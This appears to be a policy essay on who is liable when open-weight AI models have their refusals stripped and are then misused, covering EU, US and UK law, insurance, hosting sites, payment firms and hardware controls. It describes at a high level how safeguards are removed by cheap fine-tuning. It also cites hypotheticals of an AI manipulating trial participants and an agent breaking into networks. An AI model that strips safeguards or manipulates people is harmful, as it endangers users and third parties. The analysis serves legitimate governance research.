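The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market, or that a business first puts to use, from 9 December 2026. Member states must have national laws in place by the same date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive on defective products, even if they cause harm years later.

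The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires victims to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive expressly covers software, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, add that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

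The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, so the pensioner almost certainly could not use it to recover her savings. If the fraud caused a recognised psychological illness, the illness would count as damage, but she would still have to show that a defective product had caused it.

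A fraud victim would have difficulty holding the model's original developer liable, because manufacturers have to allow for reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals describe such use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and fraud, though predictable, is not lawful. However, a manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable even if a third party's act contributed to the damage, for example when a hacker exploits a security flaw. The victim would therefore have to persuade a court that refusals anyone can remove in minutes are themselves a defect, as a weak lock might be.

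### Modified and free models under the Directive

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. If product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

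This wording creates a problem for careful developers. If Norvale's risk assessment predicts that people will remove Heron's refusals, greywren could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. Hacker and Holweg avoid the problem by using the AI Act's threshold, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under that law also becomes a new manufacturer. Under Hacker and Holweg's own risk-based test, greywren would be both, but might be neither if courts looked only at the Commission's one-third compute test.

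It is also unclear whether greywren acted outside Norvale's control. The Directive's definition of control includes authorising or consenting to a modification. Norvale's licence allows anyone to modify Heron, so a victim could argue that Norvale authorised the change in advance and remains liable for it. Norvale would reply that permission to modify a model is not consent to every modification. The recitals protect manufacturers who merely make it technically possible to connect other components, or who don't prohibit such connections, but they do not cover open licences. No court has yet decided this.

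Norvale can escape liability if the change was outside its control and it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it released Heron. Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier is liable. If both the original and the modification contributed, Norvale and the modifier may both be liable. The comparison might be clear for weapons instructions, but less so for a letter from a grandson in trouble, which the original Heron would probably also write if the request looked innocent.

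Greywren has a simpler defence, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, uploading such software to an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market unless the uploader does so commercially. A hobbyist who gives away a stripped model would therefore usually fall outside these rules even if identified. Charging for the model would make the supply commercial, as would collecting personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

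The exclusion does not protect a company that builds such a model into a commercial product. The company is liable for defects in the model, even though the person who gave it away is not. If a business sold a chatbot based on greywren's model, victims would therefore have an identifiable defendant to sue.

### When nobody can identify the manufacturer

The European Union has also planned for cases where victims can't easily find or sue the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim against a company that provides at least two services such as storing, packing and dispatching the product.

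If the victim can't identify any of these parties in the EU, they can ask any distributor to name one of them or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within one month is liable itself. The same rule covers online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, but only if the marketplace leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself or controls the trader who does.

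This rule is the Directive's most direct answer to anonymity, since it gives everyone who sells a product a reason to know where it came from. It suits a shop that sells unbranded chargers, but it depends on there being a commercial distributor, and models shared free of charge may not have one.

Suppose that a man uses modelbarn's copy of the stripped Heron to ask how much of a medicine he can take. The original would have refused and told him to see a doctor, but this version names a dangerous dose, and he ends up in hospital. His injury is damage of a covered kind, although a defendant might argue that bad advice is information, which the recitals do not treat as a product. The six steps in the example would then lead to these results:

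| Step | Who acts | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Heron | Norvale | Possibly liable if the release was commercial and the defect already existed or arose within its control |
| Download | The programmer | Not liable for downloading |
| Removal of the refusals | The programmer | Not liable before supplying the model or using it commercially |
| Upload | greywren | Excluded if the upload was non-commercial |
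| Compression and republication | modelbarn | A distributor only if the supply was commercial |
| Copy on a memory stick | The friend | Not liable for a private gift |

Hugging Face would probably not be liable under the marketplace rule, because greywren is not a trader and the page shows greywren's username as the publisher. Norvale is the only realistic defendant, and it has several defences.

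The Directive would help the injured man more once he had found someone to sue. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the man need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The manufacturer can't use a licence disclaimer to limit its liability to him.

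Victims normally have three years to sue, starting only when they know, or should know, who the responsible party is, so the period does not run out while the manufacturer stays hidden. However, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, and a manufacturer who remains anonymous that long permanently escapes liability. A substantially modified product gets a new ten- or 25-year period.

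Claims outside the Directive depend on national law, which covers a wider range of harm. But Hacker and Holweg note that victims usually have to prove fault, which can be impossible when several parties have shaped a model. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it.

The Directive also allows member states to compensate victims through existing or new national schemes when nobody is liable, or when those who are liable are insolvent or no longer exist. Such schemes exist in other fields, but the Directive does not require any country to create one for AI. Under the Directive, the schemes should preferably not use public revenue, though the recitals leave that choice to each country. The schemes cover people harmed by defective products, so the injured man would still have to show that the model was defective.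 The pensioner would need a scheme that also covered financial losses from fraud.

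## Should the original developer pay for harm that strangers do with its model?

Norvale, the fictional company that released Heron, is the only party a victim can be sure of finding. It also had the first chance to act, by testing a copy of Heron with the safeguards removed and then publishing a weaker model or none at all. A company can also buy insurance against what strangers might do with its model, but greywren can't, being known only by a username.

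If the law made Norvale pay for harm done with Heron, a victim would no longer need to identify greywren. She would still have to show that the offender used Heron or a model derived from it. Ancestry tests can help with that only if the police recover the model file.

Norvale would answer that it committed no crime and had no way to stop one. How much weight that defense should carry depends largely on the size of the harm, and the best-developed proposals deal with the largest harms.

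### Liability for catastrophes

Gopal and colleagues, who ran the hackathon on the 1918 influenza virus, made their proposal in 2023, while European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. A draft of the Act would have made whoever released a model liable for foreseeable harm. Gopal and colleagues pointed out that if someone planned an attack using a model stripped of its safeguards, the liable party would probably be the unknown person who had stripped and published it, not the original developer.

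Under their scheme, lawmakers would first define a catastrophe by deaths, economic damage or both, for instance as a fraction of what Covid-19 caused. A developer that had released its weights would be liable for damage above that threshold, whoever caused it and whether the model contributed directly or indirectly. It would also be liable if an employee or an outside attacker leaked the weights. The catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, and a claimant would need evidence that the risk was known.

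Developers would have to insure against this liability or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would want to know whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, so developers would hire outside evaluators to test it, and the government would not have to prescribe the tests. More thorough testing would lower the premium by reducing the insurer's uncertainty, and a model that could not feasibly help anyone cause a catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure.

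The idea comes from nuclear power, where plant owners pay for the damage their plants cause, regardless of fault. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability, which Gopal and colleagues treat as optional. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) also draws lessons from nuclear power for AI losses that are catastrophic but insurable. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a plant's owner runs the reactor and can shut it down, whereas Norvale can't control a copy of Heron that someone has downloaded. The site of a nuclear accident is also known, while investigators of an epidemic might never learn that the person who caused it had used a model.

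The pensioner would get nothing from this scheme, because her loss is far below any plausible threshold.

### What the insurance would cost

Suppose an insurer believes there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone will use a particular released model to cause $10 billion of harm. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. A company that can train a large model can afford that. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 million a year, which is more than the estimated cost of renting the processors that trained the largest Llama 2. Many developers would then keep their weights private.

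| Yearly chance of a $10 billion harm | Expected yearly cost with full liability | With liability capped at $1 billion | For an uninsured developer with $50 million in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $1 million | $50,000 |

The last column shows the judgment-proof problem again, so the insurance would have to be compulsory. A cap also weakens the incentive to take care, but by less.

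Nobody knows which row is right, and ten years without a catastrophe would be little help in deciding. The chance of such a decade is 99 per cent if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and 99.99 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000. Watching 100 similar models for ten years would be more informative if their risks were independent, since the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 37 per cent at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower. But by then developers would be releasing much more capable models, and the old record might not apply to them.

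A wrong estimate also distorts precautions. If leaving virology papers out of the training data would halve the risk, it would save a developer $5 million a year at the highest estimate and $50,000 at the lowest. A developer has little reason to leave the papers out if its insurer underestimates the risk, while an overestimate may prevent a useful release.

Insurers may also refuse to offer cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but that insurers are adding exclusions as losses mount, and that catastrophic risks are a separate problem. Whoever insures those risks must be able to pay out $10 billion, however small the premium. If no one will write the policy, a law requiring insurance would in effect ban release.

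The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that consequence. He would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer nor raise enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. He also argues that uncertainty about the risk is no reason to prefer regulation, because a regulator must estimate the same risk to decide how strict to be, and must do so earlier and with less information.

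### Damages for near misses

Some harms, such as a $1 trillion catastrophe, are too large for any insurer or developer to pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from cases where compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

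In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks or pressures people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. The court adds that sum as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million for each person harmed. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the harm, as this one would be at 200 times. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

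Charging a developer for how much worse an incident might have been suits a system whose operator is known. Anonymous misuse would produce fewer cases in which a court could do this. Suppose someone makes a poison with the help of a model stripped of its safeguards, and three people fall ill. If the police find the computer, a court can estimate how much worse the attack might have been and charge the model's developer accordingly. Otherwise, the case looks like any other poisoning, and the developer pays nothing.

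Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly when such warning cases are unlikely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might concentrate on preventing small, embarrassing incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them. He suggests setting the highest punitive damages for small harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

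Weil rejects a cap on developers' liability like the one for nuclear power. He argues that developers should bear even the most extreme risks because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas engineers know how to make a reactor safe. His argument is sound on incentives, but a cap also makes a risk easier to insure, and without one insurers may not offer developers a policy.

He thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of its Llama 4 model. He would not extend liability to more remote effects. For example, if Chinese companies learned from Llama 4 and the added competition led OpenAI to release something carelessly, he thinks Meta should not have to pay for the resulting harm.

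### Everyday misuse and unpaid benefits

Nuclear law covers an activity in which almost any serious accident is a disaster. A general-purpose model also contributes to many small wrongs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers it implausible to make the developer pay for all of them. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency, and another that helps a criminal spread more malware by making email more efficient to send. Strict liability for every misuse would make both developers pay. American courts have imposed much less liability for ordinary products. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

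Heron's role in the fraud on the pensioner is closer to these examples than to a biological attack. The ability to write a convincing letter is useful to almost everyone, and Norvale could not have removed it without ruining the model.

Ramakrishnan also worries about benefits that developers don't get paid for. Suppose Heron saves its users $40 million a year, Norvale earns $2 million a year from selling support for it, and the expected harm is $10 million a year. The benefits to society far exceed the harm. But if Norvale has to pay for the harm, it loses $8 million a year and will keep the weights private.

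Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that building a system should be profitable if it does more good than harm. That may be true of a company that charges for access, but one that gives its model away collects very little of the value. Weil's better answer, in his article on tort law, is that governments should subsidise useful AI directly instead of letting developers pass their risks on to others. In this example, a subsidy of a little over $8 million would be enough. The government would have to estimate how much good a free model does, which may be as hard as estimating the harm.

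Under negligence law, a court can count a model's benefits when it decides whether releasing it was reasonable. But Weil points out that a developer can satisfy the law by taking well-established precautions. Only strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to look for better ones.

### Control, size and reach

Developers can't realistically monitor how people use a released model or prevent misuse, as opponents of liability have long argued. Gopal and colleagues quote this objection from the European debate. But Norvale knew this before publishing Heron, and liability is meant to influence the decision to publish. A developer that can't correct its model after release should test it more carefully beforehand. The objection has some force for insurance, since an insurer can't reward a developer for good conduct after release if the developer can no longer do anything.

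A more practical worry is that large developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them. The AI Alliance, an industry group, made this argument when it campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that the law should not treat openness as a defence, because giving something away does not entitle the giver to hurt people with it. He compares such a defence to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from claims by people they had injured.

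Lawmakers can spare small groups by applying liability only to very large or dangerous models. Under the scheme of Gopal and colleagues, a harmless model would carry no extra premium, but someone would have to pay for the tests that showed it was harmless. An exemption would not fully protect small groups, because most of them build on models that large companies have released. If those companies stopped publishing their weights, a university team working on a Basque model would suffer even though it was exempt from liability.

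Liability in one country may also push people towards models from another. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. An American judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets or business in the United States, and Weil doubts that a treaty on enforcing such judgments is feasible. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a developer that failed to do so could not deploy any AI system there. A large company with American customers would probably comply, but a ban would do little to stop Americans from downloading a model from a server abroad.

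New rules come too late to influence the release of models that people have already downloaded. The AI LEAD Act might still help some victims get compensation, because it would apply to any lawsuit begun after its enactment, even if the conduct and the harm came earlier.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan expects it to make them less willing to investigate and disclose new ones, since whatever they find may become evidence against them. Gopal and colleagues' scheme would have this problem because a claimant must show that the risk was known, so a developer that never tested its model might have a better defence than one that did. Compulsory insurance would encourage testing if insurers refused to cover untested models or charged much more for them.

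### Negligence, thresholds and safe harbours

Several liability rules would hold the developer responsible for less than the full harm. The most modest relies on negligence, which Ramakrishnan describes as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Product liability might not cover a free release, because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that negligence can include failing to prevent other people's foreseeable crimes, but that courts have not yet clarified how this applies to publishing weights.

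In a negligence case, a court could ask whether Norvale had tested a stripped copy of Heron, and whether the results justified publishing Heron. Claimants might have trouble answering these questions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many of the companies developing the most advanced systems disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance.

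Courts might also set a poor standard of care. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, courts, legislators and agencies disagree widely about what counts as reasonable care, and the emerging customs come mainly from companies that keep their weights private. Every open release could look careless by those customs. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also sees shortcomings in relying on tort law during the transition to advanced AI.

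Strict liability above a high threshold of harm avoids disputes over whether a developer took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would cover harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only companies that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run could be liable, and only for models capable of causing such harm. For five years after release, a company that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any model derived from them.

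The bill exempts smaller modifiers, distributors and users, although other laws would still apply to them. Victims would therefore claim against a large company without having to find anyone else. The five-year limit makes the liability easier to price, but stripped copies can circulate for much longer. The bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would still have too little reason to prevent one. The bill would not cover Norvale if Heron were its largest model.

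In a statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold proposed that the type of harm determine when strict liability applies. He recommended it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For malicious use of stolen or openly released weights, he suggested that Congress consider either strict liability or a duty to keep weights secure.

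A safe harbour instead protects developers who meet set conditions. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over users' misuse. Ball recognises that the scheme doesn't suit open models well, since their developers often can't monitor use and can't guarantee that safeguards will stay in place. He calls the solution unclear, though in 2025 he thought the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk.

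If a certifier did approve an open release, people harmed by an anonymous user would lose the only defendant they could find. The public would have to rely on the precautions taken before release to make such harm less likely. Open developers can meet conditions about disclosure more easily than conditions about control. The RISE Act, another Senate bill, would make legal protection depend on publishing documentation about the model and its full prompt specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Norvale could publish these as easily as a company that hosts its own model.

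The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, also proposes a "safe harbor for open weights", but the protection is from antitrust law. It would let leading companies cooperate against security threats, such as the theft of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbor would not protect them from claims over misuse, though a passed evaluation might help them show that they had taken reasonable care.

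### Modified copies in American bills

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the early version that Weil discussed, developers had to adopt a list of safeguards unless they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. The list included protection against unauthorised modification and a "kill switch", neither of which works on a downloaded copy. Weil expected the bill to hold back open development and thought the danger justified this. He thought the bill was too lenient because developers would be liable only if they had failed to take the listed precautions.

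The bill also covered "derivatives". According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposed the bill, these included unmodified copies, copies that someone had changed after training and copies combined with other software. Reason thought this would require superhuman foresight from developers. Some misuse is hard to foresee, but developers can expect that people will remove a model's refusals.

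Under the final text of SB 1047, fine-tuning would have made someone else the responsible developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model just above the bill's minimum size, that compute threshold is about 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third test. In the EU, a modifier who stays below the threshold normally takes on none of a provider's duties. For smaller changes, SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified copy, even if its safeguards had been removed for $200.

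Federal proposals differ on whether they would cover a stranger's misuse. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, among other things. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that businesses deploying a system may be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. An open licence permits modification, so a court would have to decide whether removing a model's refusals was unauthorised.

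The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An example would be an AI agent that broke into a stranger's network while carrying out an innocent task. As described there, the draft doesn't cover deliberate misuse by third parties, such as the messages to the pensioner, because the model did exactly what the fraudster asked. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan drafted, also focuses on harm that AI agents cause (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Recent incidents involving agents have also intensified the debate in Europe, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules since the EU abandoned its proposed directive.

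A broader draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That duty could cover stripped models, since developers can foresee that people will make them. A court would still have to decide what Norvale should have done to prevent the harm, short of keeping Heron's weights private.

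## Can hosting sites, computing providers and payment firms be made responsible instead?

The stripped version of Heron spread partly because Hugging Face stored greywren's file and let anyone download it. Other modifiers rent processors, take card payments, or rely on businesses that run models for customers. These companies have addresses and assets, so the authorities can regulate them even when nobody can find the modifier.

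### When to burden a third party

Gatekeeper liability is liability for failing to prevent someone else's misconduct. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose it on people who neither commit nor mainly profit from the misconduct but might be able to prevent it. Typical examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

Kraakman set four conditions for holding a gatekeeper liable. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter serious misconduct, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go elsewhere. The law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

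Penalties on greywren are clearly too weak, because greywren will probably never face one. It is harder to tell whether a gatekeeper could stop greywren or whether greywren could go elsewhere. An auditor makes a good gatekeeper because a company can't sell shares to the public without one, but greywren can fine-tune a small model without a computing provider and publish it without Hugging Face.

### Paying only when the wrongdoer can't be reached

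In *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?*, Perry and Zarsky (2015) studied a similar problem, in which someone posts a damaging falsehood under a pseudonym and the victim needs someone to sue.

American law generally lets victims sue only the speaker. In the 1990s, one court cleared CompuServe over a newsletter it had not reviewed, while another held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it exercised some editorial control. The two decisions gave sites a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects sites from most claims over their users' posts. Israeli law is roughly the opposite. A site there can be liable for supervising its users carelessly, but courts have no procedure for making it identify them. In Europe, victims can often sue both the site and the speaker. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that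 an Estonian news site was liable for anonymous comments even though it had a system for removing them on request.

If only the uploader is liable, many uploaders will escape liability, but a hosting site that is liable has to check every model. Suppose a site hosts 2 million models and reviewing each one costs $20. Reviewing them all would cost $40 million, while tracing the uploaders behind 1,000 complaints, at $1,000 each, would cost $1 million. Making both the site and the uploader liable can mean paying for both the reviews and the tracing.

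Perry and Zarsky propose "residual indirect liability", under which the speaker alone is liable if the victim can reasonably reach them, and otherwise the site hosting the statement is liable. They see England's Defamation Act 2013 as a move in this direction. Under the Act, a site can lose its defence if the victim can't identify the speaker, complains to the site and gets no proper response. The site can respond properly by supplying the speaker's contact details or by removing the statement.

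Under the English version, Hugging Face could take down modelbarn's copy of Heron and owe nothing to the man who took a dangerous dose of medicine on the model's advice. Because removal is so easy, the site would rarely try to find out who modelbarn was. Under the stricter version, it would have to pay his damages unless it could identify an uploader against whom he could enforce a judgment. The site would then have a strong reason to verify uploaders' identities before publishing their models, and to refuse people in countries where he could not enforce one. American courts could probably not apply the stricter version unless Congress changed Section 230.

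The rule works better for defamation than for models. A libelled person can see the statement and knows which site published it, and removing the statement stops much of the harm. The pensioner does not know that a model wrote the messages she received. Even a victim who recognised the model would probably complain only after others had copied it. A court would also have to decide whether the person to be reached was greywren, who removed the refusals, or modelbarn, who published the copy that did the harm.

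A site could also escape liability by naming someone who can't pay. Perry and Zarsky consider this a minor problem for defamation, where the harm is often small enough for the speaker to cover. They suggest extending the site's liability where speakers normally can't pay. That extension could matter a great deal for models. If greywren had $200,000 and the harm came to $10 million, naming greywren would leave $9.8 million unpaid.

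### What each intermediary can see and stop

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | Files, uploaders' accounts and connection data | Downloads from its own pages | Other sites, file-sharing networks, memory sticks |
| Installation registry | Which models people request, and from which internet addresses | Installation with a single command | Installing the file by hand |
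| Computing provider | Accounts, payments and the amount of computing used | Use of its machines | A home computer or a less careful provider |
| Payment firm | Who pays whom, and how much | Card sales and subscriptions | Giving the model away or taking cryptocurrency |
| Service that runs models | Accounts and, if it keeps them, requests and answers | Single requests, customers or whole models | Downloading the weights |

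A hosting site is the only intermediary in the table that normally has the modified file before the public does. It could delay uploads from unverified accounts and test each model with a set of harmful requests. The test would be rough, because Lin and colleagues found that models with safeguards also comply with some harmful requests. The site would also need a policy on base models, which have had no safety training, because banning every model that fails to refuse would remove many of the models that researchers and companies build on.

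Hosting sites sometimes act against a model because of what it produces. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Its maker had published it under his own name, so he was easy to identify. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

Registries matter because many programmers use whatever is easiest to install. If the installation service that 10a Labs linked to the growth in applications removed models stripped of their safeguards from its catalogue, programmers would have to find a model file and load it by hand. This takes a few minutes, which would deter some casual users but not someone planning a fraud.

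Payment firms have already pushed websites into identifying uploaders, without waiting for a court or legislature to act. In December 2020, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of child abuse videos there, and within days the site took down millions of videos from unverified users. Mastercard later required adult sites on its network to verify the identity of everyone who uploads or appears in their material.

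Payment pressure has also affected AI models. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 over explicit content. The same month, payment pressure led it to ban models designed to imitate real people. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Payment pressure would have had no direct effect on greywren, who never charged anyone.

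Businesses that run modified models for customers come closest to meeting Kraakman's conditions. They choose which models to offer, and they can read requests and close accounts. The operators of the role-play service that Lin and colleagues described, for instance, were able to remove prompts about child abuse. A strict rule for such services would push some customers towards running models at home, but many people lack the equipment or patience.

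### Identity checks for cloud customers

The United States has considered making computing providers identify their customers since January 2021, when President Trump signed an order aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large computing cluster.

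In January 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses. Providers would first have had to identify which customers were foreign, so in practice Americans would have faced questions too. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, in January 2025, but left his own 2021 order in place, which preserved the basis for identity checks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required identity checks, but only for customers renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

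The federal proposal's reporting duty would miss almost every modification. Suppose greywren fine-tunes Heron on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. At six operations per weight for every token, the work takes about 2.4 × 10^16 operations, roughly one four-billionth of the 10^26 reporting threshold. A gaming graphics card that performs 50 trillion operations a second would finish in eight minutes.

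The identity check had no such threshold and would have covered a foreign customer who rented one processor for an hour. The check might help police who already knew which provider to ask, but greywren did not need a provider.

Identity checks would be more useful for the largest open models, because most people need rented machines to modify or run them. An American rule would cover American providers, but a determined customer could look for a provider abroad or use someone else's account.

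### Hardware that records or limits training

Some researchers want to use chips to collect evidence of how models are trained. In a 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs, Yonadav Shavit proposed that specialised AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The chips' owner would keep records of each training run, and an inspector could later check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

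Shavit designed the system to catch large training runs and deliberately excluded consumer devices. This protects the privacy of people who use a computer at home, but it also means that greywren's eight-minute run on a gaming card would leave no snapshot for an inspector.

In remote attestation, a related technique, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and someone elsewhere can check the signature. A data centre could use this to prove that it was running an approved model. But to stop home modification this way, consumer chips would have to refuse any model without an approved signature. They would block the stripped version of Heron, but also the Basque version until somebody approved it.

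Limits on consumer chips have also failed before. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card that was meant to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that lifted the limit, and by May 2022 outsiders had defeated it on later cards too. Fine-tuning would be harder for a chip to detect than mining, which has a fairly recognisable pattern of calculation, because fine-tuning uses much the same arithmetic as running a model. A new limit would also not affect the cards people already own.

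### Rules that attach to the file

A legislature can instead make the file itself unlawful. Police can then seize it and a hosting site can remove it, even if nobody learns who made it.

Britain has chosen this approach for models that produce child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. The official text still marked the offence as not in force in late August.

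The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal, but the fine-tuned models that produced them were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online, had discovered an anonymous web page with links to models imitating 128 named victims. Under the Act, the authorities could prosecute a person in Britain who knowingly kept one of those models even if nobody identified the page's owner.

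A hosting site does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This is much like the English defamation rule, except that a site cannot avoid liability by naming the uploader instead of removing the file. The exemption gives sites little reason to look for such files, because a site that never tests its uploads is less likely to know what they contain.

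The offence is narrowly worded. It covers only images, so a text model with its safeguards removed, such as greywren's, falls outside it, however disturbing the stories it writes. A prosecutor must also show that someone made or adapted the model to create abuse images. The UK government says the offence targets people who optimise models for that purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. It is less clear whether the offence would cover an image model if someone removed all its filters with no particular purpose in mind.

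A companion offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, covers making or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images and carries up to three years in prison. It applies if a reasonable person would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of images without consent. Hosting sites are also protected if they remove a tool promptly. Possession alone is not an offence under this provision. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

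Sites could find known illegal models automatically, as many already do with pictures. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced new codes that will make pornography sites compare uploads with a database of known abuse material. No one has to view a picture or know who posted it. Exact matching would work for model files too, but changing a single weight defeats it. Comparing weights still works after such changes but can flag too many models. Every model built from Heron is related to every other, so a simple ancestry test would flag the Basque version as well as greywren's.

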